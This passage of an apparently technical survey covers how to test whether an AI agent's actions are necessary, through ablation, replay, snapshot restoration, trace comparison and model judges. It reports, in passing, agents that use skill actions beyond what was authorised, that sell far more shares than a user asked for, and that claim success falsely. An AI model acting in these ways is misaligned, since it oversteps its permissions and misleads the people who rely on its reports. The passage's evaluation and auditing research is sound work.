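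Replacing the action with a different one can show whether a weaker action would have been enough. This is a different question from the one removal answers, because the substitute may do part of the original's work. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses substitution to repair failed runs in a simulated online shop's back office. A second model reads the failed run and proposes one replacement action, and the original agent then continues. On 62 failures, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points compared with control runs, which put the agent's original action through the same procedure. Canale and Soulis discard any free text in the replacement action so that the second model cannot pass the agent a plan. A dummy result or substitute in a necessity test needs the same care, because a message such as "upload disabled for testing" could change how the agent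 behaves.

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, rejects removal altogether because it puts the agent in a situation unlike any it normally meets. The alternative is to sample the action again from the agent's own model. The objection is serious when the aim is to explain a past run's outcome. It is less serious when the aim is to decide whether to delete an instruction or withdraw a permission, because the agent will then have to work without it anyway. Resampling also fails for actions the agent always takes. If the instructions make the agent upload its report every time, each new sample produces another upload and the measured effect is zero, which Mahale describes as the absence of a measurement.

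There is some evidence that removing an action disturbs the agent. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed a web agent's chosen action from its list of valid actions and ran the model again. In 38% of cases, the model hallucinated a choice instead of picking another valid action. If the task fails after a removal, the failure may show only that the agent handled the missing action badly.

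The kind of change also matters when testers damage a step instead of removing it. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) inserted 3,868 single faults of fifteen kinds into successful coding runs. Of these faults, 35.7% made the run fail, but the rate ranged from 0.4% for shortening the context to 99.2% for duplicating a retry loop. The faults did not all affect the same steps, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, a tester who reports that "changing" an action had no effect needs to say what the change was.

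### How to continue after the removal

After removing the action, the tester can replay the remaining recorded actions unchanged, let the agent continue from that point, or start the whole task again.

**Replaying the recorded actions** shows whether those particular actions still achieve the goal. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TrajEvolve*, use it to label steps in simulated households and a simulated web shop. Removing a step can make later ones impossible, since an agent that never picked up a knife cannot wash it. Let D(t) be the set of later steps that become impossible without step t. The method removes t and D(t) together, replays the rest and calls t redundant if

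V(τ \ ({t} ∪ D(t))) = 1,

where V is 1 if the task succeeds and "\" means "without". No model has to run, because the program only repeats recorded actions.

In one example, the agent has to put a clean knife on a side table. It goes to two drawers and opens them (steps 0–3), finds no knife, then takes one from the countertop, washes it in the sink and puts it on the table (steps 4–9). If the trip to the first drawer is removed, the agent cannot open that drawer, but the task still succeeds, so both steps are redundant, as are the two steps for the second drawer. If the washing is removed, every later action is still possible, but the knife on the table is dirty, so washing is necessary. A test that checked only for impossible actions, and not the final result, would miss this.

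The drawers count as redundant only in hindsight. Replay, like RedundancyBench's formula, cannot properly test steps that only gather information, so Wen and colleagues label all such steps necessary without testing them. Applying their rule to the repository assistant would mean testing only the write and the upload, and labeling the reading of the key file necessary.

A failed replay does not prove that the removed step was necessary either. In another example, an agent opens a cabinet, goes to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes out some clothes. If the tester removes only the return, the task fails because the agent is still in the bathroom when it tries to take the clothes. But the agent could have skipped both the detour and the return. Wen and colleagues reduce this problem by testing steps in order and leaving out any they have already found redundant.

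For a coding task, it can be enough to rerun the tests on the final code. *TRIM*, a method by Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues (2026), removes groups of edits from a coding agent's patch, then single files and edits, and keeps each removal if the tests still pass. In one repair to the Linux kernel, the agent had changed 21 lines, but only three of the changes were necessary. This method shows which edits the finished patch needs, but not whether the agent needed to make the others along the way, since a failed fix may have shown it where the bug was.

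**Letting the agent continue** shows whether it could have managed without the action. Canale and Soulis restore the situation just before the chosen step, carry out the replacement action and add its result to what the agent sees. The same agent then chooses all later actions. If it lacks information, it can look elsewhere, and if it is stuck in the bathroom, it can walk back to the cabinet.

This freedom can also invalidate the test. Suppose the tester removes the upload from the repository run but leaves the skill's instructions in the agent's context. The agent sees that it has not uploaded the report and uploads it at the next step. The run then succeeds, but it still includes the upload. To prevent this, the tester has to block the action for the rest of the run, and must again decide what a blocked action should return.

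The new run can quickly diverge from the original. In the web-agent study, the agent chose the same action at the next step in only 28% of pairs of altered and original runs, and the pages it reached had a word-level similarity of 0.52 out of 1. Some of this difference may have been chance, but comparing the traces step by step after that point would be of little use.

An agent that continues can also repeat the work that the tester removed. In the coding runs from Wang and colleagues, the median successful trace had 127 steps, counting each message as a step. They looked for small subsets of these steps from which the task would still succeed, and the median trace needed only four. But the agent kept working on its own after carrying out the retained actions, so it could redo much of what the tester had left out. The result therefore doesn't show that the other 123 steps were unnecessary.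 It shows how small a head start the agent needed, and for some tasks it may have needed none. The diagnostic tool in *VERSE* itself stops after the recorded actions and does not call a model, so it would test whether those actions are enough on their own.

Mahale gives a mathematical account of the difference. Let y be the outcome of the recorded run and Y the outcome after a change to action k:

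- direct effect = E[Y | action k changed, later actions as recorded] − y
- total effect = E[Y | action k changed, later actions chosen again] − y

E means the average. In Mahale's example, half of the outcome y depends on a retrieval, which can be 0 or 1, and half on a later tool call, which copies the retrieval nine times in ten. In the recorded run both are 1, so y is 1. Mahale then redraws the retrieval by tossing a fair coin. If the tool call stays at 1, the average outcome falls to 0.75, a direct effect of −0.25. If the tool call is allowed to respond to the new retrieval, the average falls to 0.5, a total effect of −0.5. Replaying the recorded actions misses the half of the retrieval's effect that comes from changing the tool call. Also, when the coin sets the retrieval to 0, the agent would make the recorded tool call only one time in ten, so the replay tests a sequence that would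 seldom occur.

**Restarting the whole task** shows whether the agent can fulfil the request with a skill that never contained the action. SkillScope works this way. The agent reads the edited instructions from the beginning, so it does not try to complete the removed step. Removing the action can also change the actions that come before it. An agent instructed to upload its report might write it in the server's format, whereas one without that instruction might write plain text. These changes would also happen if the developer published the edited skill, so a full restart is the best test for decisions about skills and permissions. It is less suitable for studying one call in one past run, because the agent may take a different route before it reaches that call.

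### Deleting an action or putting it behind a condition

A rerun shows whether an action was necessary only for the request that the tester ran. *Not All Skills Help* (2026) describes an instruction for an agent to check that names in a note matched its user's contacts before requesting payments. The instruction's estimated effect was +0.50 on tasks for settling shared expenses, because some names were ambiguous, and −0.67 on tasks within a single app, because the agent wasted effort on irrelevant contacts. The average over all tasks was −0.03. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that the instruction had almost no effect, and one who tested only single-app tasks would delete it.

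Wu and colleagues measured what happens when a developer acts on such verdicts too broadly. They took the 95 skills in their labelled set that SkillScope had correctly flagged, with 279 over-privileged actions between them, and simply removed or neutralised those actions. They then ran 249 legitimate tasks. They compared the results with a second version of the skills, in which each action remained available under a condition that depended on the request:

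| | Actions removed | Actions behind a condition |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 144 of 249 (57.8%) | 249 of 249 (100%) |
| Output equivalent to the original | 130 of 249 (52.2%) | 236 of 249 (94.8%) |
| Core trace equivalent to the original | 112 of 249 (45.0%) | 232 of 249 (93.2%) |

To write the conditions, SkillScope groups the test requests by what the user wants done, the object involved and the destination. It then looks for what separates the requests that need the action from those that don't. For the skill that tracks work sessions, the agent may send the report only if the user explicitly asks for it to go to that Telegram recipient. SkillScope writes such conditions into the instructions and leaves the agent to interpret them, because users can phrase the same request in many ways. If the action is part of a script, SkillScope splits the script so that the agent can run the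 part it needs.

Wu and colleagues attribute the advantage to this dependence on the task. In the repository example, SkillScope would flag the upload because of the local request, and deleting the upload would then break the synchronisation request. But this may not explain all 105 failures. Some of the deleted actions may have been unauthorised but necessary, and some deletions may have broken the surrounding code. The researchers also deleted all of a skill's flagged actions together, about three per skill on average, although SkillScope had tested them one at a time. If two actions can substitute for each other, a task may succeed without either one but fail without both.

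Agents do not always follow the conditions. Across the test requests, the original skills led to 472 over-privileged uses of an action, and 54 remained after the edits. When the researchers installed the edited skills in four commercial coding agents, between 27 and 38 of the 279 actions still occurred. In some cases, the surrounding text distracted the agent from the condition. The number of tasks, 249, is also the number of paths that SkillScope's own requests had triggered, so the tasks were probably the requests from which it derived the conditions. With a new kind of request, a condition might block an action the task needs.

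## Restoring the environment for a rerun

An ablated run shows the effect of removing an action only if everything else starts the same. Suppose the repository assistant has written its report to disk, and the tester then reruns the task in the same folder without the write. The old report is still there, so the task looks complete and the write falsely appears unnecessary.

Files are only part of what a tester has to restore:

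| What must match | What can go wrong for the repository assistant |
|---|---|
| Files and databases | The old report makes the write look unnecessary |
| Clock | "Recent commits" now covers a different week |
| Random-number state | A simulated server fails on a different request |
| Login tokens | The server refuses the agent, with or without the action |
| Message history and memory | A saved note tells the agent that it has already uploaded the report |
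| Replies of outside services | A website that answered before now returns an error |

The agent's memory is easy to overlook. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a complete rollback must remove cancelled turns from the saved session, so the agent can't reload them, and undo recent writes to long-term memory.

### Getting back to the point before the action

If the tester restarts the whole task, a fresh copy of the starting environment is enough. To change one action in the middle of a run, the tester has to recreate the state the agent had reached by then. One way is to start from a fresh copy and repeat all the earlier actions.

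In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) started each rerun of a coding agent in a new container, an isolated copy of the files and software that the task needs. A program repeated the recorded commands up to a chosen point, gave the model the recorded message history and let it continue. Of 11,702 repeated commands, all but one gave the same return code as before.

A return code shows little more than whether a command succeeded. A command that lists recent commits can succeed in both the original run and the rerun but print different commits. Canale and Soulis use a stricter check in their simulated shop, comparing every observation with the recorded one, byte for byte, before they change anything. This works because the shop is deterministic, so any mismatch means the restoration has gone wrong. On an ordinary computer, timestamps and process numbers also change from run to run, so the tester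 has to decide which differences to ignore.

Record-and-replay is an older technique from software debugging. During the original run, a recorder logs every input that could differ in a rerun, such as the time, random numbers and network replies. During the replay, the program receives the logged values instead of new ones, so its ordinary code runs exactly as it did before. For an agent, as Shah notes, the recorder must also save the output of each call to the model.

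*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SymTrace, a system that replays the recorded results of model and tool calls up to a chosen point and then lets the agents continue live. Before returning a recorded result, SymTrace checks that the new request matches the recorded one in content and position, and it stops at the first mismatch. The researchers used it on 536 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on web tasks.

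The rebuilt part always matched the record, but the same failure recurred in only 80.8% of replays, compared with 68.0% when the researchers restarted the whole task. In 71% of the cases, the replay reused only two or three recorded events. After those events, the models could act differently and outside services could return different responses. In one case, Wikipedia answered the original request normally but rejected the replayed one with a "too many requests" error.

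Returning a tool's recorded result does not reproduce the tool's effects. If the replay returns the recorded message "report saved" without running the write, no report exists on disk, and a live upload afterwards will fail. Luan and colleagues therefore guarantee the rebuilt history only if the tester separately resets, isolates or restores any outside state that matters.

### Snapshots with a missing piece

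A snapshot saves the state at one moment, so the tester can return to it without repeating the earlier actions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested how well this works in a simulated environment where tool calls fail at random at a rate of 5% or 20%. A fixed program chose the actions instead of a model, so any difference between runs had to come from the environment. At each of 24 points, they compared the live run with runs restored from a snapshot.

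The restored snapshots behaved differently from the live run in 9 of the 24 states at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher one. They still passed the usual test, since each restored state had the same hash (a digital fingerprint of its contents) as the saved one, and five restored copies always behaved like one another.

The copies differed from the live run because they drew different random numbers. A computer usually draws these from a fixed sequence, which depends on a starting number called the seed. The snapshot did not record the live run's position in the sequence, so all five copies resumed from the same wrong position. Every difference disappeared when Pakhomov and Nijkamp either saved the position as well or rebuilt the state by repeating the earlier actions.

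The benchmark's checker, a program that tests whether the final state shows that the agent completed the task, gave the same result every time because the fixed program retried each failed call until it worked. A real agent might give up or try another tool, so its result could change.

Starting from the wrong position in the random number sequence matters more if the tester compares the ablated run with the original recording than if they compare it with a control run from the same snapshot. But removing the action can itself shift the sequence. If the removed tool call would have used one random number, the next call receives that number instead and may fail where it succeeded before. In a single pair of runs, this failure would look like evidence that the removed action was necessary.

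A restoration can also fail without raising an error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tried to restore saved database files in AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates everyday apps such as email, payments and music, but AppWorld kept using the databases already in memory. The researchers noticed only because they compared the databases' contents afterwards. After such a failure in a necessity test, the ablated run could start with the removed action's effects already in place.

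### The AppWorld replay study

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) measured how many old AppWorld runs they could reproduce and examined what the usual checks miss. They re-executed the recorded code, without calling a model, from 71 runs in which a 2024 version of GPT-4o had failed its task. They replayed each run twice with the declared configuration, including its random seed, and twice more with the seed also reset before every interaction with the environment, for a total of 284 attempts.

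A run passed the strict check if both replays met three conditions. The printed output had to match the original, apart from line endings and surrounding spaces. The twelve files that record changes to the databases had to match byte for byte. Finally, the benchmark's tests had to give the same overall result, with the same numbers of passes and failures. Liu and Lu also counted how many runs passed weaker checks:

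| What had to match | Declared settings | Seed reset before each interaction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, databases and tests | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 | 26 |
| Databases and tests | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 | 4 |
| Tests only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 | 0 |

One run was too slow to finish in either setting, even with a limit of ten minutes, so its final state is unknown.

Most of the gap came from login messages. When an agent logs in to an AppWorld app, it receives a token that identifies it in later requests. The app sets the token's expiry time at random. With the declared settings, 25 runs failed the strict check because a printed expiry time had changed. Liu and Lu ran the rest of the code anyway, and 24 of the 25 ended with matching databases and test results. All 41 runs with at most one login request passed the strict check, both with the declared settings and with the seed reset. Of the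 30 runs with more than one login request, one passed with the declared settings and 27 passed with the seed reset.

The strict check rejects many runs that end in the right state. But a live agent, unlike recorded code, could react to a changed expiry time, so ignoring that difference in a rerun may not be safe.

In the other four runs that failed with the declared settings, the output and test results matched but the databases did not. Liu and Lu inspected the contents and found real differences in the phone app's data, including its text messages and password-reset codes. The tests did not detect these differences because they check only specified requirements of the task.

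### States that pass the checks and then behave differently

Even the strict check can miss a difference between restored states. One run, with 20 logins, passed it in both settings, and the databases had identical contents. Liu and Lu then made the same request in both restored states, asking an app to send a password-reset code to the same address. The app gave the same reply in both cases but stored different data, because the two states were at different positions in the random sequence. Setting the same seed just before the request removed the difference. Both codes could be valid, so the difference alone would not change whether an agent completed its task.

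The difference in the same run's login tokens mattered more in practice. Its logins produced 20 different tokens with the declared settings, but resetting the seed made them all produce the same token, as they had in the original run. None of the checks could detect this difference, because the run printed only its first token and AppWorld keeps the list of cancelled tokens outside the databases.

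Liu and Lu exposed the difference between the two states by logging out with the latest token and then trying the first one. With the declared settings, the first token still worked, and the program could read data and add to the playlists. With the seed reset, logging out had also cancelled the first token, so the app refused both requests. When Liu and Lu made the latest token identical to the first in both states, the app refused the requests in both. When they made the tokens different, the app accepted the requests in both, although only one of the two planned comparisons finished.

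An environment that reissues cancelled login tokens could distort a necessity test. Suppose an agent logs out and later logs in again to finish its task. If each login gives it a new token, the second login is necessary. If the second login returns the cancelled token, the task fails with or without that login. A tester who looked only for a difference between the two runs would find none and wrongly call the login unnecessary. To avoid this, the tester should draw no conclusion unless the control run, which includes the second login, completes the task.

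Resetting the seed before every action stops a removed action from shifting the random numbers that later actions receive, but it can also produce identical values where they should differ. Giving each action its own seed, based on the action's identity, would probably avoid both problems.

The checker can interfere too. AppWorld's tests can change which database its export function reads. If Liu and Lu had exported the databases after running the tests, they would have accepted 58 instead of 68 runs with the seed reset. A tester should therefore save the final state before running the checker.

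Liu and Lu also replayed 12 runs from BFCL, a benchmark in which models call functions, and found no differences. About three-quarters of the calls went to a simulated file system, so this was a narrow test. They then copied that file system but deliberately left out the current folder. The copy passed a check of its visible state, but the next command created a file in the wrong place.

The AppWorld runs all came from one old version of the benchmark and one old model. All of them had failed, whereas a necessity test normally starts from a successful run. The replays used no live agent. The results show that a strict check can miss restoration errors, but not how often those errors would change a verdict about necessity.

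### When recorded responses stop fitting

Once the tester removes an action, later responses in the recording may no longer be right. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) lets developers choose which steps come from the recording and which run live, a method called cut-point replay. The developer marks each point where the agent calls a model, calls a tool or decides which step comes next, and Chronicle saves the input and output there. In a replay, it returns the saved outputs except at the points the developer chose to run live.

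One of the six test incidents shows why the repaired tool has to run live during a replay. A user wanted a trade worth about $1,000, but the agent treated the amount as a number of shares and sold about $190,000 worth. The repaired tool has a limit that blocks the sale. If the replay returns the recorded result of the sale, the tool never runs, so the result is the same with or without the limit.

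Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the repaired tools across the six incidents. A test that took every response from the recording detected none of them, while a test that ran the tool and the final model call live detected 51. Most of the changes the live test missed could not affect the result for the recorded input. The models in these incidents were simple simulations, so the experiment tests the replay method but does not show how reliable it is with a real agent.

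A necessity test that took every later response from the recording would have the same problem, and every action would look unnecessary.

Matching requests to saved responses is also harder after a removal. Chronicle matches them by order, so the third call to a tool receives the third saved response. If the tester removes the first of twelve diff reads, the agent's request for the second diff would receive the first diff. Chronicle reports an error when the number of calls differs from the recording, so the tester would probably find out, but Chronicle does not detect calls that only change order. Comparing the content of each request, as SymTrace does, is safer. Even then, a saved response is reliable only if the recorded request fully determined it. A tool that reads the clock or a database can give a different answer to the same request.

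Gonuguntla switched to a different model 30% or 70% of the way through a recorded coding run and measured how much of the remaining recording still applied before the new model first chose a different action. That share was 3–8% after the early switch and 34–39% after the late one. The original model did not always repeat its own actions either. In control runs that kept the original model, the share ranged from 27% to 86%, depending on the model and whether the point was early or late.

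Switching the model probably changes later choices more than removing one action does. The measure also counts differently worded commands as different, even if they have the same effect. Still, a tester should not expect a recording to replace the environment for long once the agent chooses its own actions. Gonuguntla also tried to predict the results of the switches from recorded runs. The prediction was wrong in all five cases where either it or the real run was a success.

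### Actions that resist rerunning

Restoring a snapshot can bring back a deleted local file, but it cannot undo a sent email or a payment. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 to Bob, crashes, and restarts from a point before the transfer. Payment services often protect against duplicate payments by checking each request's reference number and ignoring repeats. But the agent generates a new number when it restarts, so the bank treats the second transfer as new and Bob receives $1,000. In an experiment with a simulated bank, all ten restored runs paid twice, while none of the ten runs without a restoration did.

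In a necessity test on a real account, each control run would pay Bob again. The original payment would also stay in the bank's records, so after a rerun without the transfer, a checker that looks for a payment to Bob would find that one and wrongly call the transfer unnecessary.

Saving the agent's progress more carefully does not solve this. If the program crashes between recording a payment and making it, it can skip the payment when it resumes, or pay twice if it makes the payment before recording it. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) concludes that the agent needs outside support, such as transactions, a guarantee that repeated requests have no further effect, or a lasting record of what has already happened. Such support is rare in research systems. In *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back.

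Whether the tester can undo a deletion depends on where the data was stored. The tester can restore a file in a container, but usually not a customer record in another company's system. If the agent sent an email, the recipient may also reply, and the reply then becomes part of the environment for the next run.

Live web pages are safer to request again, but they change, and a site may limit requests. If a page changes between the control run and the ablated run, the tester may wrongly attribute any resulting difference to the missing action.

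A saved login to an authenticated service may have expired by the time of the rerun. The service may also have marked a single-use approval as used, even though the restored agent still holds it. Zheng and colleagues found that a service that doesn't track used approvals will accept one again, so a restored agent could take an approval for deleting one customer's data and use it to delete another's. If the service does track them, it will reject the approval and the control run will fail.

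### Sandboxes, mocks and recorded responses

To test such actions safely, the tester has to replace the real service with something else. A sandbox runs real programs in isolation from everything outside. A mock is a simplified imitation of a service, and recorded responses are a real service's earlier replies. Each can cause errors in both directions:

| Replacement | How a necessary action can look unnecessary | How an unnecessary action can look necessary |
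|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | It blocks the action, which then achieves nothing in either run | It blocks another source that the agent could have used instead |
| Mock | It accepts a request that the real service would refuse | It lacks a function that the agent could have used instead |
| Recorded responses | The reply stays the same even though the removal should have changed it | There is no saved reply to the agent's new request, so the run fails |

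Suppose the repository assistant has to log in before it uploads the report. In a sandbox with no network, both the login and the upload fail. If the assistant reports the problem and a lenient judge accepts the local summary instead, removing the login doesn't change the result. The login would also look unnecessary if a mock server accepted uploads from anyone, or if a recorded reply confirmed the upload whether or not the assistant had logged in. To test whether the login is necessary, the replacement for the real server has to track who has logged in and refuse uploads from everyone else.

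The tester can combine a container, a mock server and recorded responses. For the repository assistant, the Git commands and file writes can run for real in a container with a fixed clock. The upload can go to a mock server that stores what it receives. Recorded responses can supply any web pages, as long as the content of each request matches the recorded request. If the agent asks for a page with no recorded response, or if the control run fails, the tester should treat the run as having no result, not as a failure of the task.

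Some services have no test account and behave in ways too complicated to imitate. For actions that change something in such a service, the tester can only use a static judge.

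## Comparing the two traces and their results

After both runs finish, the tester has a trace, a final state and an answer from each, and must decide whether the ablated run still completed the task. The traces will differ because the ablated run lacks at least the removed action. The tester can delete that action from the original trace before comparing them, but other differences usually remain, because agents reword commands and reorder steps from run to run even when no action is removed.

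*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) measured how much repeated runs of the same task differ. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 synthetic errors in financial data three times each, choosing whether to repair, escalate or quarantine each error. All three runs reached the same decision in 84% of cases, but they used the same set of tools in only 56% and called them in the same order in only 26%. A tester who required the same calls in the same order would therefore have found a difference in about three-quarters of the cases, even though no action had been removed. The 84% figure may be too high, because the program recorded "quarantine" whenever it couldn't find a valid decision in the model's answer.

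Newer models also vary between runs. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran two of them three times on each of 100 cases, half data errors and half suspicious transactions. The scores below are the average percentage of runs that match the most common result for their case, so with three runs they cannot fall below 33%.

| What is compared | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1 | 94.2 |
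| Tool names in order | 69.4 | 66.9 |
| Tool names, arguments and results in order | 51.5 | 45.0 |

Some of these differences are harmless. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order and escalated the error to a human in every run, but worded its reason differently each time. It also worded its search of earlier fixes differently, and one search found nothing while the other two found a record of 50 similar cases. A good comparison should ignore the reworded reason but not the empty search result.

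### Six ways to compare the same two runs

Suppose the repository assistant does its task once with the upload and once without:

| Step | Original run | Ablated run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the commits since "1 week ago" | Lists the commits since "7 days ago" |
| 2 | Opens the diffs | Reads the key file |
| 3 | Reads the key file | Opens the diffs |
| 4 | Writes the report to disk | Writes the report to disk in different words |
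| 5 | Uploads the report | |

Both reports list the same two risky commits. As before, the upload was necessary only if the user asked for synchronisation as well as a local summary. The next table compares this pair in six ways, ordered roughly from strictest to loosest. For the first three, the tester deletes the upload from the original trace before comparing.

| What has to hold | Does it hold? | Verdict for a local summary | Verdict for summary and synchronisation |
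|---|---|---|---|
| Same text throughout | No | Necessary (wrong) | Necessary |
| Same actions and arguments in order | No | Necessary (wrong) | Necessary |
| Same set of tools | Yes | Unnecessary | Unnecessary (wrong) |
| Same changes to stored state | No, the server has no copy | Necessary (wrong) | Necessary |
| The checker passes the ablated run | Depends on the request | Unnecessary | Necessary |
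| A judge thinks the goal was met | Depends on the request | Unnecessary | Necessary, if the judge notices the missing copy |

The first four comparisons don't depend on the request, so each gives the same verdict in both columns, and one of those two verdicts must be wrong.

Comparing exact text or ordered actions mostly causes false negatives, because the agent often does something else differently. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* defines an exact match as the same tool calls in the same order. In its Agent Development Kit documentation, Google recommends exact matching, including arguments, for tasks that depend on a precise sequence of calls. Summarising commits isn't such a task, though a fixed payment procedure might be.

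Some software gives partial credit instead. Pydantic offers a score based on the longest common subsequence, the longest series of calls found in both traces in the same order, with gaps allowed. If L is its length, precision is L divided by the number of calls in the new trace, and recall is L divided by the number in the expected one. Once the tester deletes the upload, both traces in the example have four calls and L is 3, so precision, recall and their F1 are all 0.75. If the tester ignores order, the score rises to 1. Neither score measures whether the user got a usable report.

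A strict comparison can produce false positives too. If the ablated run had repeated the other four actions exactly, the traces would match even if the user wanted the report on the server. A match shows only that the removed action did not influence the other actions, so the user may still have needed the action's own effect.

Comparing only the set of tools ignores the order of the calls, which is useful when an agent has to check both the weather and the events in a city, as in an example from LangChain. But it causes more false positives, because an agent can use the same tools on the wrong things. If removing the log read makes the assistant open the diffs of last year's commits, the remaining tools still match. It can also produce a false negative when the agent reads a file with a shell command instead of the file tool.

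Two runs that take the same actions with the same arguments in the same order must also use the same set of tools. But runs that use the same tools can produce different results. In three of the suspicious-transaction cases in *Replayable Financial Agents*, for example, GPT-OSS 20B called the same tools in the same order in every run but did not always reach the same decision.

Comparing the final stored state can overstate the need for writes and understate the need for reads. Removing a write usually changes the final state, so if the states must be equal, nearly every write looks necessary. Reading a file usually changes nothing, so if an agent reads diffs and summarizes them in a chat message instead of a saved file, removing the reads leaves the state the same and they look unnecessary. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark for agents in real computing environments, instead defines a set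 of acceptable final states, in which the agent has made the required changes and preserved the relevant existing data. This set has to come from the request, so it is already a kind of checker.

All comparisons of traces also depend on complete records. In a separate experiment, Khatchadourian took the records of 48 runs and deleted either the first call or every call from each. Agreement between repeated runs stayed perfect because the same calls were missing from all of them. A check for required tools detected the deletions in 24 of the 48 runs, and a second log, kept by the program that executed the calls, showed them in all 48. In a necessity test, if the recorder misses network requests made inside scripts, the trace could fail to show that the ablated run still uploaded the report.

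### Putting traces into a standard form

Before comparing traces, a tester can normalise them by rewriting them in a standard form that removes trivial differences. In the example, "1 week ago" and "7 days ago" would become the same date. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) describes a program that checks an agent's tool calls, their arguments, the resulting state and the values in the answer. The program ignores differences in capitalisation, spacing and accents, converts dates and times to one format, and treats a meeting's attendees as an unordered set. Without time conversion, the share of runs it accepted fell from 46.8% to 44.1%.

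Normalising too much hides real differences. Khatchadourian advises ignoring the order of fields in a tool's input if the tool ignores it, but not ignoring a changed account number. Khatchadourian also warns against discarding fields just to raise the agreement score. Shortening the repository assistant's uploads to "send report" would make an upload to the team's server look the same as one to a stranger's Telegram account.

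Stored states need similar treatment. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) executes each function in the function-calling benchmark BFCL and compares the state before and after to find what the function changes. The comparison leaves out the random-number generator, a clock reading and two other internal values. That is reasonable for finding what a call changed, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that a run restored from a snapshot without the generator's position can behave differently from the live run.

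### SkillScope's two tests

SkillScope reduces each trace to an ordered list of actions, each with its object and a short version of its arguments. A language model receives the two lists, both outputs, the user's request, the action under test and its source in the skill. It then applies the two conditions from SkillScope's definition: a core-flow test, which also covers required side effects, and a goal test.

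In the example, the two lists differ in the order of two reads and in the missing upload. The judge should ignore the order of the reads, but whether the missing upload matters depends on the request.

The model must give a reason for its verdict and cite the evidence it used. A program checks that the answer is complete and consistent and that the citations refer to evidence the model received. If the answer fails these checks, the model tries again. After five failed attempts, SkillScope marks the case as unresolved. The checks catch an invented citation but not a misreading of real evidence.

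A case in *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows why the goal test is not enough on its own. In a simulated support desk, the agent must check that a customer is eligible before it issues a refund, but the refund tool works without the check. If a tester removes the check for an eligible customer who is due a full refund, the customer still receives the right amount and the same reply. The run passes the goal test but skips a required step in the procedure, so it should fail the core-flow test. The judge can recognise that failure only if the tester supplies the procedure with the request.

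Removing an action can also leave the core flow and side effects intact but make the run fail the goal test. Suppose the repository assistant reads a list of the team's sensitive modules before deciding which commits are risky. Without the list, it still opens the log and the diffs and saves a report, but the report names the wrong commits.

Mohammadi also tested how well a judge notices such faults, by inserting single faults into correct support-desk runs. Four of the six types of fault left the agent's reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter model that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. But it flagged the matching correct runs equally often, so it had not detected the faults. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. However, it missed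 most of the false promises that Mohammadi inserted into replies, which is a reason to ask a judge about the steps and the result separately.

A judge that flags faulty and correct runs equally often can also mislead an ablation test. If the judge would have rejected the original run too, its rejection of the ablated run is not evidence that the removed action was necessary. The tester should therefore have the judge assess each run separately, without revealing which is the original.

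The core-flow test can also be too strict. The agent completed 249 tasks after Wu and colleagues put actions behind conditions. A judge that required an equivalent core trace would have rejected 17 of them.

### Four judges, the same test

Wu and colleagues tested four models as the judge on 737 cases, each pairing an action with a request. Human annotators had labelled 507 of the cases over-privileged and 230 acceptable.

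| Judge | Precision | Recall | Acceptable cases flagged (of 230) | Over-privileged cases missed (of 507) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 93.47% | 93.10% | 33 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.05% | 87.18% | 23 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89.66% | 88.95% | 52 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85.94% | 84.42% | 70 | 79 |

These scores cover authorisation as well as necessity, so they are not error rates for the necessity test. Precision also looks high partly because 69% of the cases were over-privileged, so a judge that flagged every case would have had 69% precision. The share of acceptable cases wrongly flagged does not depend on this mix. It ranged from 10% for Claude to 30% for Gemini.

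Wu and colleagues suggest that Claude missed more cases because it was stricter when comparing the two runs. It may have treated ablated outputs as different when only the wording or minor details had changed, and so called the removed actions necessary. This is plausible, but the scores don't establish it. A judge misses an over-privileged action only if it considers the action both authorised and necessary, so Claude may also have interpreted the requests as permitting more.

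Rerunning the task gives a model judge better evidence, but the result still depends partly on the judge's opinion.

The measured effect of a change can depend heavily on the judging method. Gurram compared 1,085 pairs of runs in which one run of each pair received a wrong argument in its first tool call. The wrong argument raised the error rate by 22.0 percentage points according to the checking program, but by only 2.5 points according to a majority vote of three language models. In an ablation test, judges this insensitive would call many necessary actions unnecessary.

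However, the judges were at a disadvantage because they compared each answer with a short description, such as "Event deleted", that did not contain the correct values. Human annotators used the same descriptions and were also unreliable. They disagreed with the program on 18 of the 85 runs that both assessed. The tools' results supported the program in 16 of those 18 cases and the annotators in none.

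### Judges and state checkers

A judge can be especially unreliable when the agent claims to have succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied runs on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench in which the agent said it had completed the task but the stored data showed otherwise. It tested whether five judges, each with five prompts, could tell these false successes from real ones.

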